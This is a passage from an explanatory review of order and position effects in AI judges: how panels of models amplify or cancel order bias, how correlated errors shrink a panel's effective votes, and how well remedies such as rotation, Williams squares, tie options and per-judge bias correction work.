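The tool predicted flips better than the judge's stated confidence, answer lengths and several other clues combined. It also worked on a second set of questions without further training. The internal activity therefore contains information about whether a verdict will depend on order, but this doesn't show that the activity causes the flips.

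Xie and Alanwar have the most direct causal evidence, although they studied batches rather than pairs. Partway through a batch, they replaced the model's earlier verdicts with verdicts from another batch and left the items' texts unchanged. This changed 7% to 23% of the decisions. When they instead kept the earlier verdicts and replaced the neighbouring texts, 9% to 26% changed. Both the earlier verdicts and the neighbouring texts therefore influence what the model decides next.

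Researchers can't run this experiment on human interviewers, because they can't replace an interviewer's memory of accepting the last applicant with a memory of rejecting her. Instead, they have to estimate the separate effects of the previous verdict and the previous applicant from the cases that happen to occur. The experiment on models shows which parts of the prompt change a decision, but not why an earlier acceptance makes the next one less likely.

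*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) attributes position bias partly to how a model is trained, but none of the studies described here tests this by changing the training data. A model might learn to favour the first answer from texts in which people put their best suggestion first, or learn to avoid runs of acceptances from human decisions that avoid them. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same comparisons, with the better answer usually first for one copy and equally often in each place for the other. If only the first copy favoured the answer shown first, the training data would be the cause.

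## Does a panel of several models cancel order effects?

A panel of AI judges can cancel an order effect if its members see the options in different orders. If they all see the same order, adding judges can make the effect worse. A skating jury has to share one order, but each model on a panel gets its own prompt, so the organiser can vary the order between judges as election officials vary it between voters.

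### Nine judges and two equal answers

Suppose nine judges compare two equally good answers, A and B, and each judge independently has a 60% chance of picking whichever answer comes first. If every prompt puts A first, A gets 5.4 of the nine votes on average, but it wins a majority 73.3% of the time. A majority vote between close answers therefore enlarges the judges' shared bias, whereas averaging would leave it unchanged.

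Condorcet's jury theorem, usually used to show that larger juries are more accurate, also applies to a shared bias. If independent judges each lean slightly towards the first answer, adding more judges makes that lean more likely to decide the result.

If five judges instead see A first and four see B first, A wins only 52.8% of the time. Eight of the judges form two groups of four whose biases cancel. The ninth, who sees A first, decides the result only when the other eight split 4–4, which happens 28% of the time. In those cases A wins 60% of the time instead of 50%, which adds 2.8 percentage points to A's total.

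The table shows how often A wins in panels of different sizes. In the last column, one more judge sees A first than sees B first.

| Judges | All see A first | Orders split |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.8% | 55.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 53.9% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 51.6% |

Splitting the orders also makes the panel more accurate. Suppose A is slightly better, so that an unbiased judge would pick it 60% of the time, and that coming first adds 10 percentage points while coming second subtracts 10. Tossing a coin to choose one order for all nine judges is fair to both answers, but it leaves more of the result to luck. A wins 90% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, or 70% on average. With split orders, A wins 76% of the time if five judges see it first and 71% if four do, or about 74% on average.

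Splitting the orders works less well when the bias is strong. If each judge picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, A wins 99.9% of the time when everyone sees it first, and still wins 70.7% of the time when five judges see A first and four see B first. With a stronger bias, the two groups of four tie more often, so the ninth judge decides more often. An even number of judges, split equally between the orders, removes A's advantage but requires a rule for ties.

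### How many votes is a panel worth?

Real AI judges are not independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli measured how much the mistakes of nine models from seven families overlapped. On two sets of 1,000 items, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On a third set, they chose the better of two explanations. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had given.

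Kohli converted the overlap in mistakes into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if *r* is 0 and as one if *r* is 1. On the first set of items *r* was 0.391, so the panel counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The average of its nine votes varied about as much as the average of two independent votes would. Adding judges could not make the panel count as more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes unless the new judges made different mistakes.

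To measure how much this reduced accuracy, Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error rates, allowing for some items being harder than others. The simulated panel was right 94% of the time on the first set, and the real panel 72%. On the other two sets, the real panel fell short by 14 and 8 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the first 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

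Some of these shared mistakes may be reasonable minority opinions, since people disagreed about many of the items. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same three sets, so human judges also share mistakes, but fewer.

Larger and newer panels have the same problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, estimated that 32 judges were worth 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on the same kinds of task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were together worth 1.41 effective votes when comparing pairs of answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

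A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. The 21 combinations of model and prompt in *SynthAVE* (2026) were worth about 2.6 votes, yet the panel beat each of its members. But in Kohli's tests, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. Hossain and colleagues found that adding weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. The larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, still slightly below the 93.3% achieved by a majority vote of the three models above.

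### Panels made from one model

The extreme case is a panel made up of one model answering the same question several times. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 in such panels with Qwen3 models, so nine votes would be worth little more than one. With MiniMax models the correlations were 0.66 to 0.71, which would make nine votes worth about 1.4 independent votes.

Extra votes from Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, barely changed its accuracy, which was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%, because when each vote is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is even more likely to be wrong.

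The nine-judge calculation also changes if the judges' votes are correlated. If nine copies of a model always agree when they see the same order, the panel picks the first answer 60% of the time, as a single copy would. Voting then doesn't enlarge the bias, but showing different judges different orders may not reduce it either.

Suppose the copies all choose whichever answer comes first on the same 20% of pairs. On the other 80%, they all agree on an answer regardless of order, choosing A for half of those pairs and B for the other half. Each copy therefore picks the first answer 60% of the time. If five copies see A first and four see B first, A wins every order-dependent pair by five votes to four. A then wins 60% of all pairs, the same share as if all nine copies had seen it first.

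Ten copies, with five seeing each order, would tie 5–5 on those pairs, and the panel could report a tie instead of a false winner. With nine copies, the organiser could alternate from pair to pair which answer five of them see first. This would stop order from favouring either answer over many pairs, but order would still decide the verdict on each of those pairs.

### Shared mistakes are not the same as shared order bias

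These correlations include mistakes of every kind, and order probably explains little of them. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time when the better answer comes first and 60% when it comes second. If they all see the same order, they tend to misjudge the same pairs, but this alone produces a correlation of about 0.05 (the variance in their error rate, 0.01, divided by 0.3 × 0.7). Nine such judges would be worth about 6.5 independent votes.

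Kohli's own checks support the same conclusion. Reversing the order of the possible labels lowered the panel's worth only from 2.18 votes to 2.15. In a separate test with pairs of answers, all nine judges favoured the answer labelled A despite instructions to ignore order, and the panel was worth 1.99 votes. The judges therefore shared an order bias, but they shared mistakes about as much on tasks that didn't involve comparing two answers.

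For the same reason, a high number of effective votes doesn't show that a panel is free of order bias. Hossain and colleagues showed this in an artificial test on 2,000 pairs. They left ten judges' votes unchanged but altered the answer key for some pairs so that the majority verdict became wrong. They chose pairs where judges with strong position biases had voted with the majority. When they had altered 20% of the pairs, the panel's apparent number of effective votes had risen from 3.4 to 6.0. Yet only 79% of the verdicts with the strongest agreement were right, compared with 90% when they had altered 5%.

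The number rose because the average correlation across the whole panel falls when mistakes are concentrated in one group of judges. The test doesn't show how often this happens in practice, but it shows that an organiser has to measure order bias separately.

### Judges that favour opposite places

Order biases can also cancel when every judge sees the same order, if some judges favour the first answer and others the second. If five judges each pick the first answer 60% of the time and four each pick the second 60% of the time, the first answer wins 52.8% of the time, the same rate as when the judges see split orders.

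Some panels contain judges with opposite biases. Hossain and colleagues built their ten judges from five small models, each with two different prompts. Every judge's accuracy differed by more than 10 percentage points depending on where the better answer appeared. Some judges did better when it came first and others when it came second. The most extreme, a Mistral model, was right 96.7% of the time when the better answer came first and 26.5% when it came second.

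In other panels, most or all of the judges favour the same position. All three of Zhang and colleagues' judges favoured the second summary, although they write that the judges' biases oppose each other and cancel. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second, in both orders, on 794 pairs, and whichever came first on one. The corresponding counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *WARP* (2026) reports a preference for the first answer in all five of its judges, each from a different company. When Li and colleagues swapped the two options in one task, the changed verdicts favoured the first option for 22 judges and the second for 7.

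Opposite biases also need to be similar in size to cancel out. Suppose two judges each pick the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and a third picks the second 95% of the time. Most of the panel favours the first answer, but the second wins 61.6% of the time, because the third judge nearly always votes for it and one more vote is enough to win.

A balance found on one task may disappear on another, or when the prompt is rearranged, as in the summary experiment. Replacing one model with a newer version could also upset the balance.

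Splitting the orders is more dependable, but the organiser shouldn't always give the same order to the same judges. Suppose five judges favour whichever answer they see first and see A first, while the other four favour whichever they see second and see B first. All nine are biased towards A, which wins 73.3% of the time. Choosing each judge's order at random for every pair prevents this from happening systematically.

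Carryover in batches is even less likely to cancel by itself, since it ran in the same direction for all three of Li and Ding's judges. Suppose each judge accepts a borderline proposal 73% of the time after a rejection and 67% after an acceptance. If the three see the proposals in the same order but decide independently, a majority accepts the borderline proposal 82% of the time when all three have just rejected the previous one, and 75% when all three have just accepted it. If each judge saw the proposals in a different random order, a proposal would rarely follow an acceptance for all three.

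### Evidence from whole panels

Few studies have measured how order affects a panel's combined verdict. Zarei and colleagues, like many others, give flip rates for single judges, and studies of panels usually pool the judges' separate votes. For example, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four model families. The judges picked the first answer 77.8% of the time, and reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. These are averages over individual judges, so they don't show how often the panel's majority changed.

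*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) comes closer to the rotation that election officials use, because it draws a new random order each time a judge ranks five answers. An answer's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, compared with 20% if order made no difference. The random orders should spread this advantage evenly among the answers, but these figures also describe separate rankings, and the study doesn't report how much of the advantage remains when the rankings are combined.

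In panels of ten judges, Li and colleagues replaced one judge's answers at a time with the answers it gave when the options were in a different order. This did not consistently increase the variety of the judges' errors, so varying the order does not seem to make similar models independent. But the experiment didn't test whether varying the order removes order bias from the panel's vote, which it could do even if the judges still shared other mistakes.

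*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that methods for combining several models' answers worked well even though the weaker models favoured option A. This is encouraging, but the result concerns accuracy, and a panel can be right equally often in two different orders while still giving different verdicts on many individual questions.

The advice in this field is stronger than the evidence supports. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using several judges and giving them the items in different orders. *CARE* (2026) warns that combining many judges can compound their biases in ways that correcting each one separately does not address.

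A direct test is to reverse the order for every judge and count how many majority verdicts change. If two answers are equally good and each judge independently picks the first one 60% of the time, a single judge would change 52% of verdicts, as calculated earlier. A panel of nine judges who all see the same order would change 60.9%, making it less stable than any of its members. If five judges saw one order and four saw the other, the panel would change 50.2%, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss.

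## Which of the human remedies work for a panel of models?

Varying the order works for AI judges much as it does for voters, and it is easier to arrange because a model can judge the same options again without remembering the first time. Varying the order works well for finding the best item, but it can mislead when the aim is to compare two groups of items. Hiding who wrote an answer does not reduce order effects. Judging each item in its own prompt completely removes the influence of the other items, which no human panel can do.

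### Random order

Most contests draw the order at random only once, so one contestant still gets the most favourable position. An organiser with AI judges can draw a new order for every prompt and average the verdicts. Li and Ding proved that if each verdict is influenced only by the one before it, enough shuffled batches will identify the best item, provided its lead is large enough.

The lead that guarantees this depends on the strength of the carryover and shrinks as the batch grows. With the estimate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, it is about 2.3 percentage points of acceptance rate in a batch of 30 proposals and about 12 points in a batch of six. The proof requires a lead because no proposal can follow itself, so each one has slightly different neighbours even when the order is random. Averaging may also work with a smaller lead.

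The orders don't have to be exactly balanced. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* compared ten random orders of the possible scores with ten orders that together put every score in every position equally often. In 10 of 12 tests, the two methods showed no detectable difference in agreement with human ratings. Varying the order mainly helped judges with a strong position bias. Where it helped, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%.

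### When averages mislead

Suppose a developer tests which of two systems writes better research proposals by comparing their average acceptance rates over many shuffled batches. System A writes one excellent proposal and one weak one, while system B writes two good ones.

| System | Odds of acceptance | Acceptance rates | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 to 1 and 1 to 3 | 96.4% and 25% | 60.7% |
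| B | 3 to 1 and 3 to 1 | 75% and 75% | 75% |

Li and Ding measure quality by the logarithm of the odds. The two systems are equal on that scale because A's first proposal has nine times the odds of B's first, and A's second has one-ninth the odds of B's second. But the logistic curve, which turns log odds into percentages, flattens near 100%, so the ninefold advantage adds only 21 percentage points while the ninefold disadvantage subtracts 50.

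B appears to lead by 14 points, and more batches only make the developer more certain of that lead. Among proposals that the judge usually rejects, the distortion reverses and favours the more varied system. The distortion would arise even if order had no effect, so shuffling can't remove it.

In Li and Ding's simulations, two groups of 15 items had the same average quality, but quality varied much more in one group. A sound test would falsely report a difference in average quality about 5% of the time. Comparing average acceptance rates did so 18.1% of the time with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150. Fitting their statistical model to the same verdicts and comparing the estimated qualities kept the rate between 3.8% and 5.5%. When one group really was better, both methods detected it about equally often.

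They also had three AI judges assess links between statistical terms, 15 found by one method and 15 by another. People had already judged the first method's links more meaningful. After 160 batches, the two ways of combining the verdicts gave different results:

| Judge | Average acceptance rates | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Agrees with people | Agrees with people |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No clear difference | Agrees with people |
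| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Contradicts people | No clear difference |

This supports the correction, but the human verdict is not a neutral standard, because it comes from a 2020 paper that Li co-wrote and that introduced the winning method.

A funder who wants to know which system would win more grants needs each system's average acceptance rate. The correction matters for comparing average quality, if log odds are a sensible measure of quality.

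### Judging each pair in both orders

Rotation gave each candidate in New York a turn at the top of the ballot. When a model compares two answers, rotation means showing it both orders, which takes twice as many judgments as showing one. A panel can instead split the orders between its judges without adding judgments, but then the organiser can't see which judges would have changed their verdicts in the other order.

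If the two verdicts conflict, the organiser can average them, call a tie, leave the pair out or pick a winner at random. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks at random, which suits a tournament that needs a winner from every match.

Keeping only the verdicts that agree in both orders can leave few to use. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges that compare edited images, reversing the order changed the verdict of one judge, qwen3.5, on 60.9% of pairs, while repeating the question in the same order changed it on only 10.5%. This rule leaves most of that judge's pairs without a winner. A more lenient version also accepts a win in one order and a tie in the other.

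Allowing a judge to call a tie can raise or lower its score, depending on the benchmark. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tried this and eight other remedies for bias on five AI judges. On MT-Bench conversations, where human judges sometimes called ties too, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with them by 4.7 percentage points, though the gain was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. On LLMBar, where one answer is always clearly better, it lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points.

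Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs like those in LLMBar, seeing each pair in both orders. It picks the right answer both times on 80 pairs and the wrong answer both times on 4, and it changes its verdict on the other 16. If it saw each pair in only one order, it would be right on about 88, because about half of the 16 would come out right. If the organiser turns all 16 into ties, the judge is right on only 80.

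The ties lose little information about each pair. Shaik and colleagues found that their judges' first verdicts were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where reversing the order made no difference, but on only 47% to 51%, about chance, of the pairs where it did. Their tool can predict many of these changes from the first verdict, so an organiser could save money by reversing only the doubtful pairs, but only with models whose internal activity the organiser can read.

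*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that judges are inconsistent mostly on close pairs, where even a well-calibrated judge would often change its verdict. A reversed verdict is therefore not always a fault, and it may be right to describe a close pair as a tie.

Averaging the two orders hides how many pairs are order-sensitive. If two systems each win 50% of 100 comparisons, each may have clearly won 50, or the judge may have picked the first answer every time. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) therefore lists the order-sensitive pairs separately. It also counts the two orders as one comparison, because treating them as independent would make the sample look twice as large as it is.

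### Offering the judge a tie

Instead of creating ties afterwards, the organiser can let the judge call the two answers equal. Zarei and colleagues tested this with their four judges of news summaries, in both prompt layouts. On its own, the option increased disagreement between the two orders in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout.

With the article first, GPT-5-mini reversed 27.1% of its verdicts when it had to name a winner. Giving it the option to call a tie cut full reversals to 12.8%, but on another 26.4% of pairs it named a winner in one order and called a tie in the other, which brought total disagreement to 39.2%. DeepSeek-V3.1 called a tie on only one of 1,200 pairs in the same layout, yet its disagreement rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, so merely mentioning a tie in the prompt changed its choices.

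The option worked better when the judge first wrote an analysis of the summaries on four criteria, such as coherence and fluency, and then compared them on each one. Together, the option and the written analysis reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same criteria without either. They also reduced disagreement in seven of eight combinations compared with naming only an overall winner. In the eighth, GPT-4o-mini with the article first, disagreement rose from 28.0% to 36.0%.

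Much of this stability came from ties. The judges called the summaries equal in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner in both on 9% to 29%. A judge that always called a tie would be perfectly consistent but useless for choosing between summaries. Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings, so it is unclear whether people would also have found so many summaries equal.

### Balancing lists and batches

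Rotation can miss some order effects when a prompt contains three or more answers. Suppose a judge gives answer A an extra point in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, but not in CBA, BAC and ACB. Rotating ABC produces only the first three orders, so A always gets the extra point. Over all six orders, A would get it half the time.

Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, show that a Williams square removes this effect because its orders come in reversed pairs. In the square for four items given earlier, ABDC is the reverse of CDBA, and BCAD is the reverse of DACB. The square needs no more prompts than rotation when the number of items is even.

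Seven models were tested on exam questions with six possible answers. For the two newest, the table shows how much of the variation caused by order remained after averaging over six prompts.

| Orders used | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Six random orders | 16.6% | 16.5% |
| Rotation | 13.5% | 11.1% |
| Williams square | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The Williams square also left the least variation for all five AI judges that Yuan and Yuan tested on sets of four answers. On the exam questions, it made the chosen answer more stable than rotation did for all seven models, but accuracy rose by only about 0.7 percentage points on average, which was below the preset threshold for evidence.

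Tests for order effects have the same blind spot. An organiser who checks a judge by rotating the answers can't detect an effect that stays the same under every rotation. Reversing some of the orders would reveal it.

For accept-or-reject verdicts in a batch, a Williams square helps less. Li and Ding simulated batches of six items, one of them slightly better than the rest, and measured how often that item ranked first. The square raised that rate by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points over random orders with a simulated judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but made no detectable difference with one based on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

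The two judges treat the first item differently. When all six items are equally good, the simulated Claude judge accepts the first 91% of the time, the second 42% and the others 51% to 54%. With so few batches, a random draw can easily put one item first too often, which gives it an unfair advantage with this judge. The Gemini judge accepts the first item 66% of the time and the others about 69%, so there is little position bias to balance. The square also helps less in larger batches, where each item rarely comes first. Fitting the statistical model to randomly ordered batches helped the Claude judge about as much as the square did.

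### Voting over reordered batches

An AI judge, unlike a jury, can mark the same batch in several orders. Xie and Alanwar had their five smaller models mark each batch of 25 in up to nine orders and took the majority verdict on every item. They then counted how many of these verdicts changed when the same item appeared in a different batch.

Voting over three orders left 71% to 76% of the flips that single orders produced, voting over five left 60% to 69%, and voting over nine left 52% to 60%. All nine orders used the same batch of 25 items, so voting could not remove the effect of which items were batched together.

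That explains only some of the remaining flips. A majority vote ignores how close each verdict was to the pass mark, so random variation cancels slowly. According to Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, a majority vote over nine orders would have left 42% to 45% of the flips even if it made no difference which items shared the batch.

Drawing new companions for every vote removes the companions' influence too, but a majority vote over fifteen batches removed only about a fifth of the disagreement with the verdicts items got when judged alone. Those solo verdicts aren't always better. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, when the majority and the solo verdict differed, the majority matched the human label more often.

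### Hiding who wrote the answer

Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer doesn't remove order effects, just as an audition screen doesn't. It may not stop favouritism either, because the text can hint at which model wrote it. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four model families compare answers from all four. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other judges. The judges also predicted text from their own family better, giving each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability on average. Accounting for this reduced the estimated favouritism by 61%, though it doesn't prove that familiarity was the cause.

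The choice of judges may therefore matter more than hiding names. An organiser can leave out judges related to a competitor, as *DLawBench* does, or include the same number from each family. A panel with a judge from the same family as one of the two competitors gave a different outcome from a balanced panel on 18.5% of comparisons.

Correcting for order can hide this favouritism. Awuni and colleagues gave each side half a win when swapping the order reversed the verdict, which happened in more than half of their pairs. The same-family advantage averaged 6.7 points across all pairs, but about 21 points among those where order made no difference. The second figure may be too high because those pairs are a selected group, but it suggests that the half-wins made a real preference look smaller.

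### One item in each prompt

Judging each item in a fresh prompt removes every effect of neighbouring items and position in the batch. Smaller batches are a poor substitute. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, judging items in batches of five instead of alone changed 9% to 16% of verdicts, and batches of fifty changed 12% to 23%.

The usual objection is the cost of repeating the instructions in every prompt. Many providers reduce this cost by storing the opening of a prompt and charging less to reuse it. Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens, each item takes 200, and stored text costs a tenth of the normal price. Xie and Alanwar's formula then gives these costs per item, in full-price tokens, ignoring the judge's output and the initial cost of storing the instructions.

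| Method | Cost per item |
|---|---|
| One item per prompt, nothing stored | 2,200 |
| One item per prompt, stored instructions | 400 |
| Batch of 25, nothing stored | 280 |
| Batch of 25, stored instructions | 208 |
| Nine reordered batches of 25, stored instructions | 1,872 |

Judging each item alone costs about twice as much as judging one batch here, but only about a fifth as much as voting over nine batches. The saving depends on putting all the shared instructions before the item and on those instructions being long enough to store. The minimum is 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model. On an organisation's own servers, reusing the instructions costs almost nothing.

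A more serious drawback is that a judge that sees one answer at a time often can't tell good answers apart. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that two answers to the same question got identical scores 67% of the time. When a judge scored four answers separately, at least two almost always tied for the best score. Comparing the answers in pairs revealed some of the differences that the scores had missed, but it brings back position effects. Judging answers one at a time therefore works better for deciding whether an answer passes than for choosing between answers of similar quality. Even then, the order in which the instructions list the possible scores can affect the result.

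### Measuring a judge's bias and subtracting it

An AI judge can also repeat a comparison as often as the organiser likes. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared answers to 80 prompts ten times in each order. With the order fixed, one judge's verdict changed in about 6% to 8% of repeats and the other's in about 3%. But repeating a comparison in the same order can't cancel a position effect.

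Once an organiser has verdicts in different orders, the bias can be estimated separately for each judge. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, do this with a simple model:

log odds of choosing A over B = quality of A − quality of B ± the judge's position bias

The bias is positive if the judge favours the first answer. The model adds it when answer A comes first and subtracts it when answer B does.

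The judge doesn't have to see any pair in both orders. Suppose it compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, and in each pair it chooses the first answer 60% of the time. Quality can't explain all three results, because A would have to be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, so the model attributes them to position. This reasoning fails if the judge really does prefer the answers in a circle, as AI judges sometimes do.

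Subtracting the bias and averaging the two orders give different results. Suppose a judge without position bias would choose A 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1), and being first multiplies an answer's odds by nine. A then wins 96.4% of the time when it comes first and 25% when it comes second, an average of 60.7%. These figures match the earlier table because both come from the same curve. A still comes out ahead in the average, but by too little, while subtracting the bias recovers the 75%.

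Each judge needs its own correction. Zhang and colleagues estimated the bias of three judges on a scale where 0 means no bias and a negative number means the judge favours the second answer. The estimates were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. One average correction for the whole panel would be far too strong for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and far too weak for Claude Haiku 4.5.

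The correction also assumes that a judge's bias stays the same from one pair to the next. In the summary experiment, moving the article reversed the preference of three of the four judges, so an organiser would have to re-estimate the bias for every new prompt layout. A judge may still disagree with people after its position bias is removed, so Cai and colleagues use a small number of human comparisons to adjust for the remaining differences.

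A version of this idea that needs fewer prompts had little effect in Yuan and Yuan's exam tests. PriDe, an existing method, estimates a model's preference for each place from a sample of questions and then removes it from a single answer. Accuracy went from 64.0% to 63.6% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 69.8% to 70.8% for Gemma-4-31B. Averaging over a Williams square raised accuracy to 69.6% and 76.5%, but took six prompts instead of one.

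### Models that ignore order

Some models are less sensitive to order because they reason before they answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that asking a model to think step by step consistently reduces position bias. Models with a built-in thinking mode, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, show almost no position bias, though they need more computation. But GPT-OSS-120B, which also reasons first, still reversed about a quarter of its verdicts in Zarei and colleagues' experiment.

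Soumik combined reasoning with other remedies by asking judges to work step by step, score five criteria and judge each pair in both orders. On MT-Bench, the combination raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A more radical solution is to change the model so that order can't matter. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) does this for a system that recommends products. While the model processes one candidate, a mask lets it use the shared instructions and that candidate's own text but hides the other candidates. The model must also number positions in the text the same way wherever the candidate appears.

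This makes the model judge items one at a time within a single prompt, with the same loss of direct comparison. Xie and Alanwar point out that for this to work on a batch of verdicts, each verdict must also not depend on the ones before it.

Another method, PINE, lets the options influence one another but aims to treat them all alike. Yuan and Yuan could use their version of it on only three of their seven models, because the others process text differently. With PINE, a model's answers could still change when the options got new letters, and the method lowered Gemma-4-31B's accuracy from 69.8% to 63.4%. All these designs require access to the model's internals, so an organiser can't add them to a commercial judge.

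### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | Result with people | Result with AI judges | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | Equal chances before the draw, but somebody still gets the best place | Averages over many orders find the best item if its lead is large enough | Can misjudge the difference between two groups |
| Both orders, or rotation | Shares the top of the ballot among candidates | Cancels a general preference for one place | Reversed verdicts leave some pairs undecided |
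| Williams square | Balances neighbours in tasting panels | Left about 5% to 7% of order variation for two models, against 11% to 14% with rotation | Small benefit in large batches |
| Voting over reordered batches | Impossible for a jury that remembers | Nine orders left 52% to 60% of flips | The other items in the batch still matter |
| Hiding the author | Uncertain effect on bias, and none on the running order | No effect on position | Judges may still favour their own model family |
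| One item per prompt | Impossible for a judge who remembers | No influence from other items | Many tied scores, and the order of possible scores still matters |
| Subtracting each judge's bias | Contests can't show the same performance in two orders | Can recover the size of a lead as well as the winner | The bias changes with the task and the prompt |
| Order-insensitive design | Impossible | Can remove order effects by construction | One version lowered accuracy, and commercial models don't allow it |
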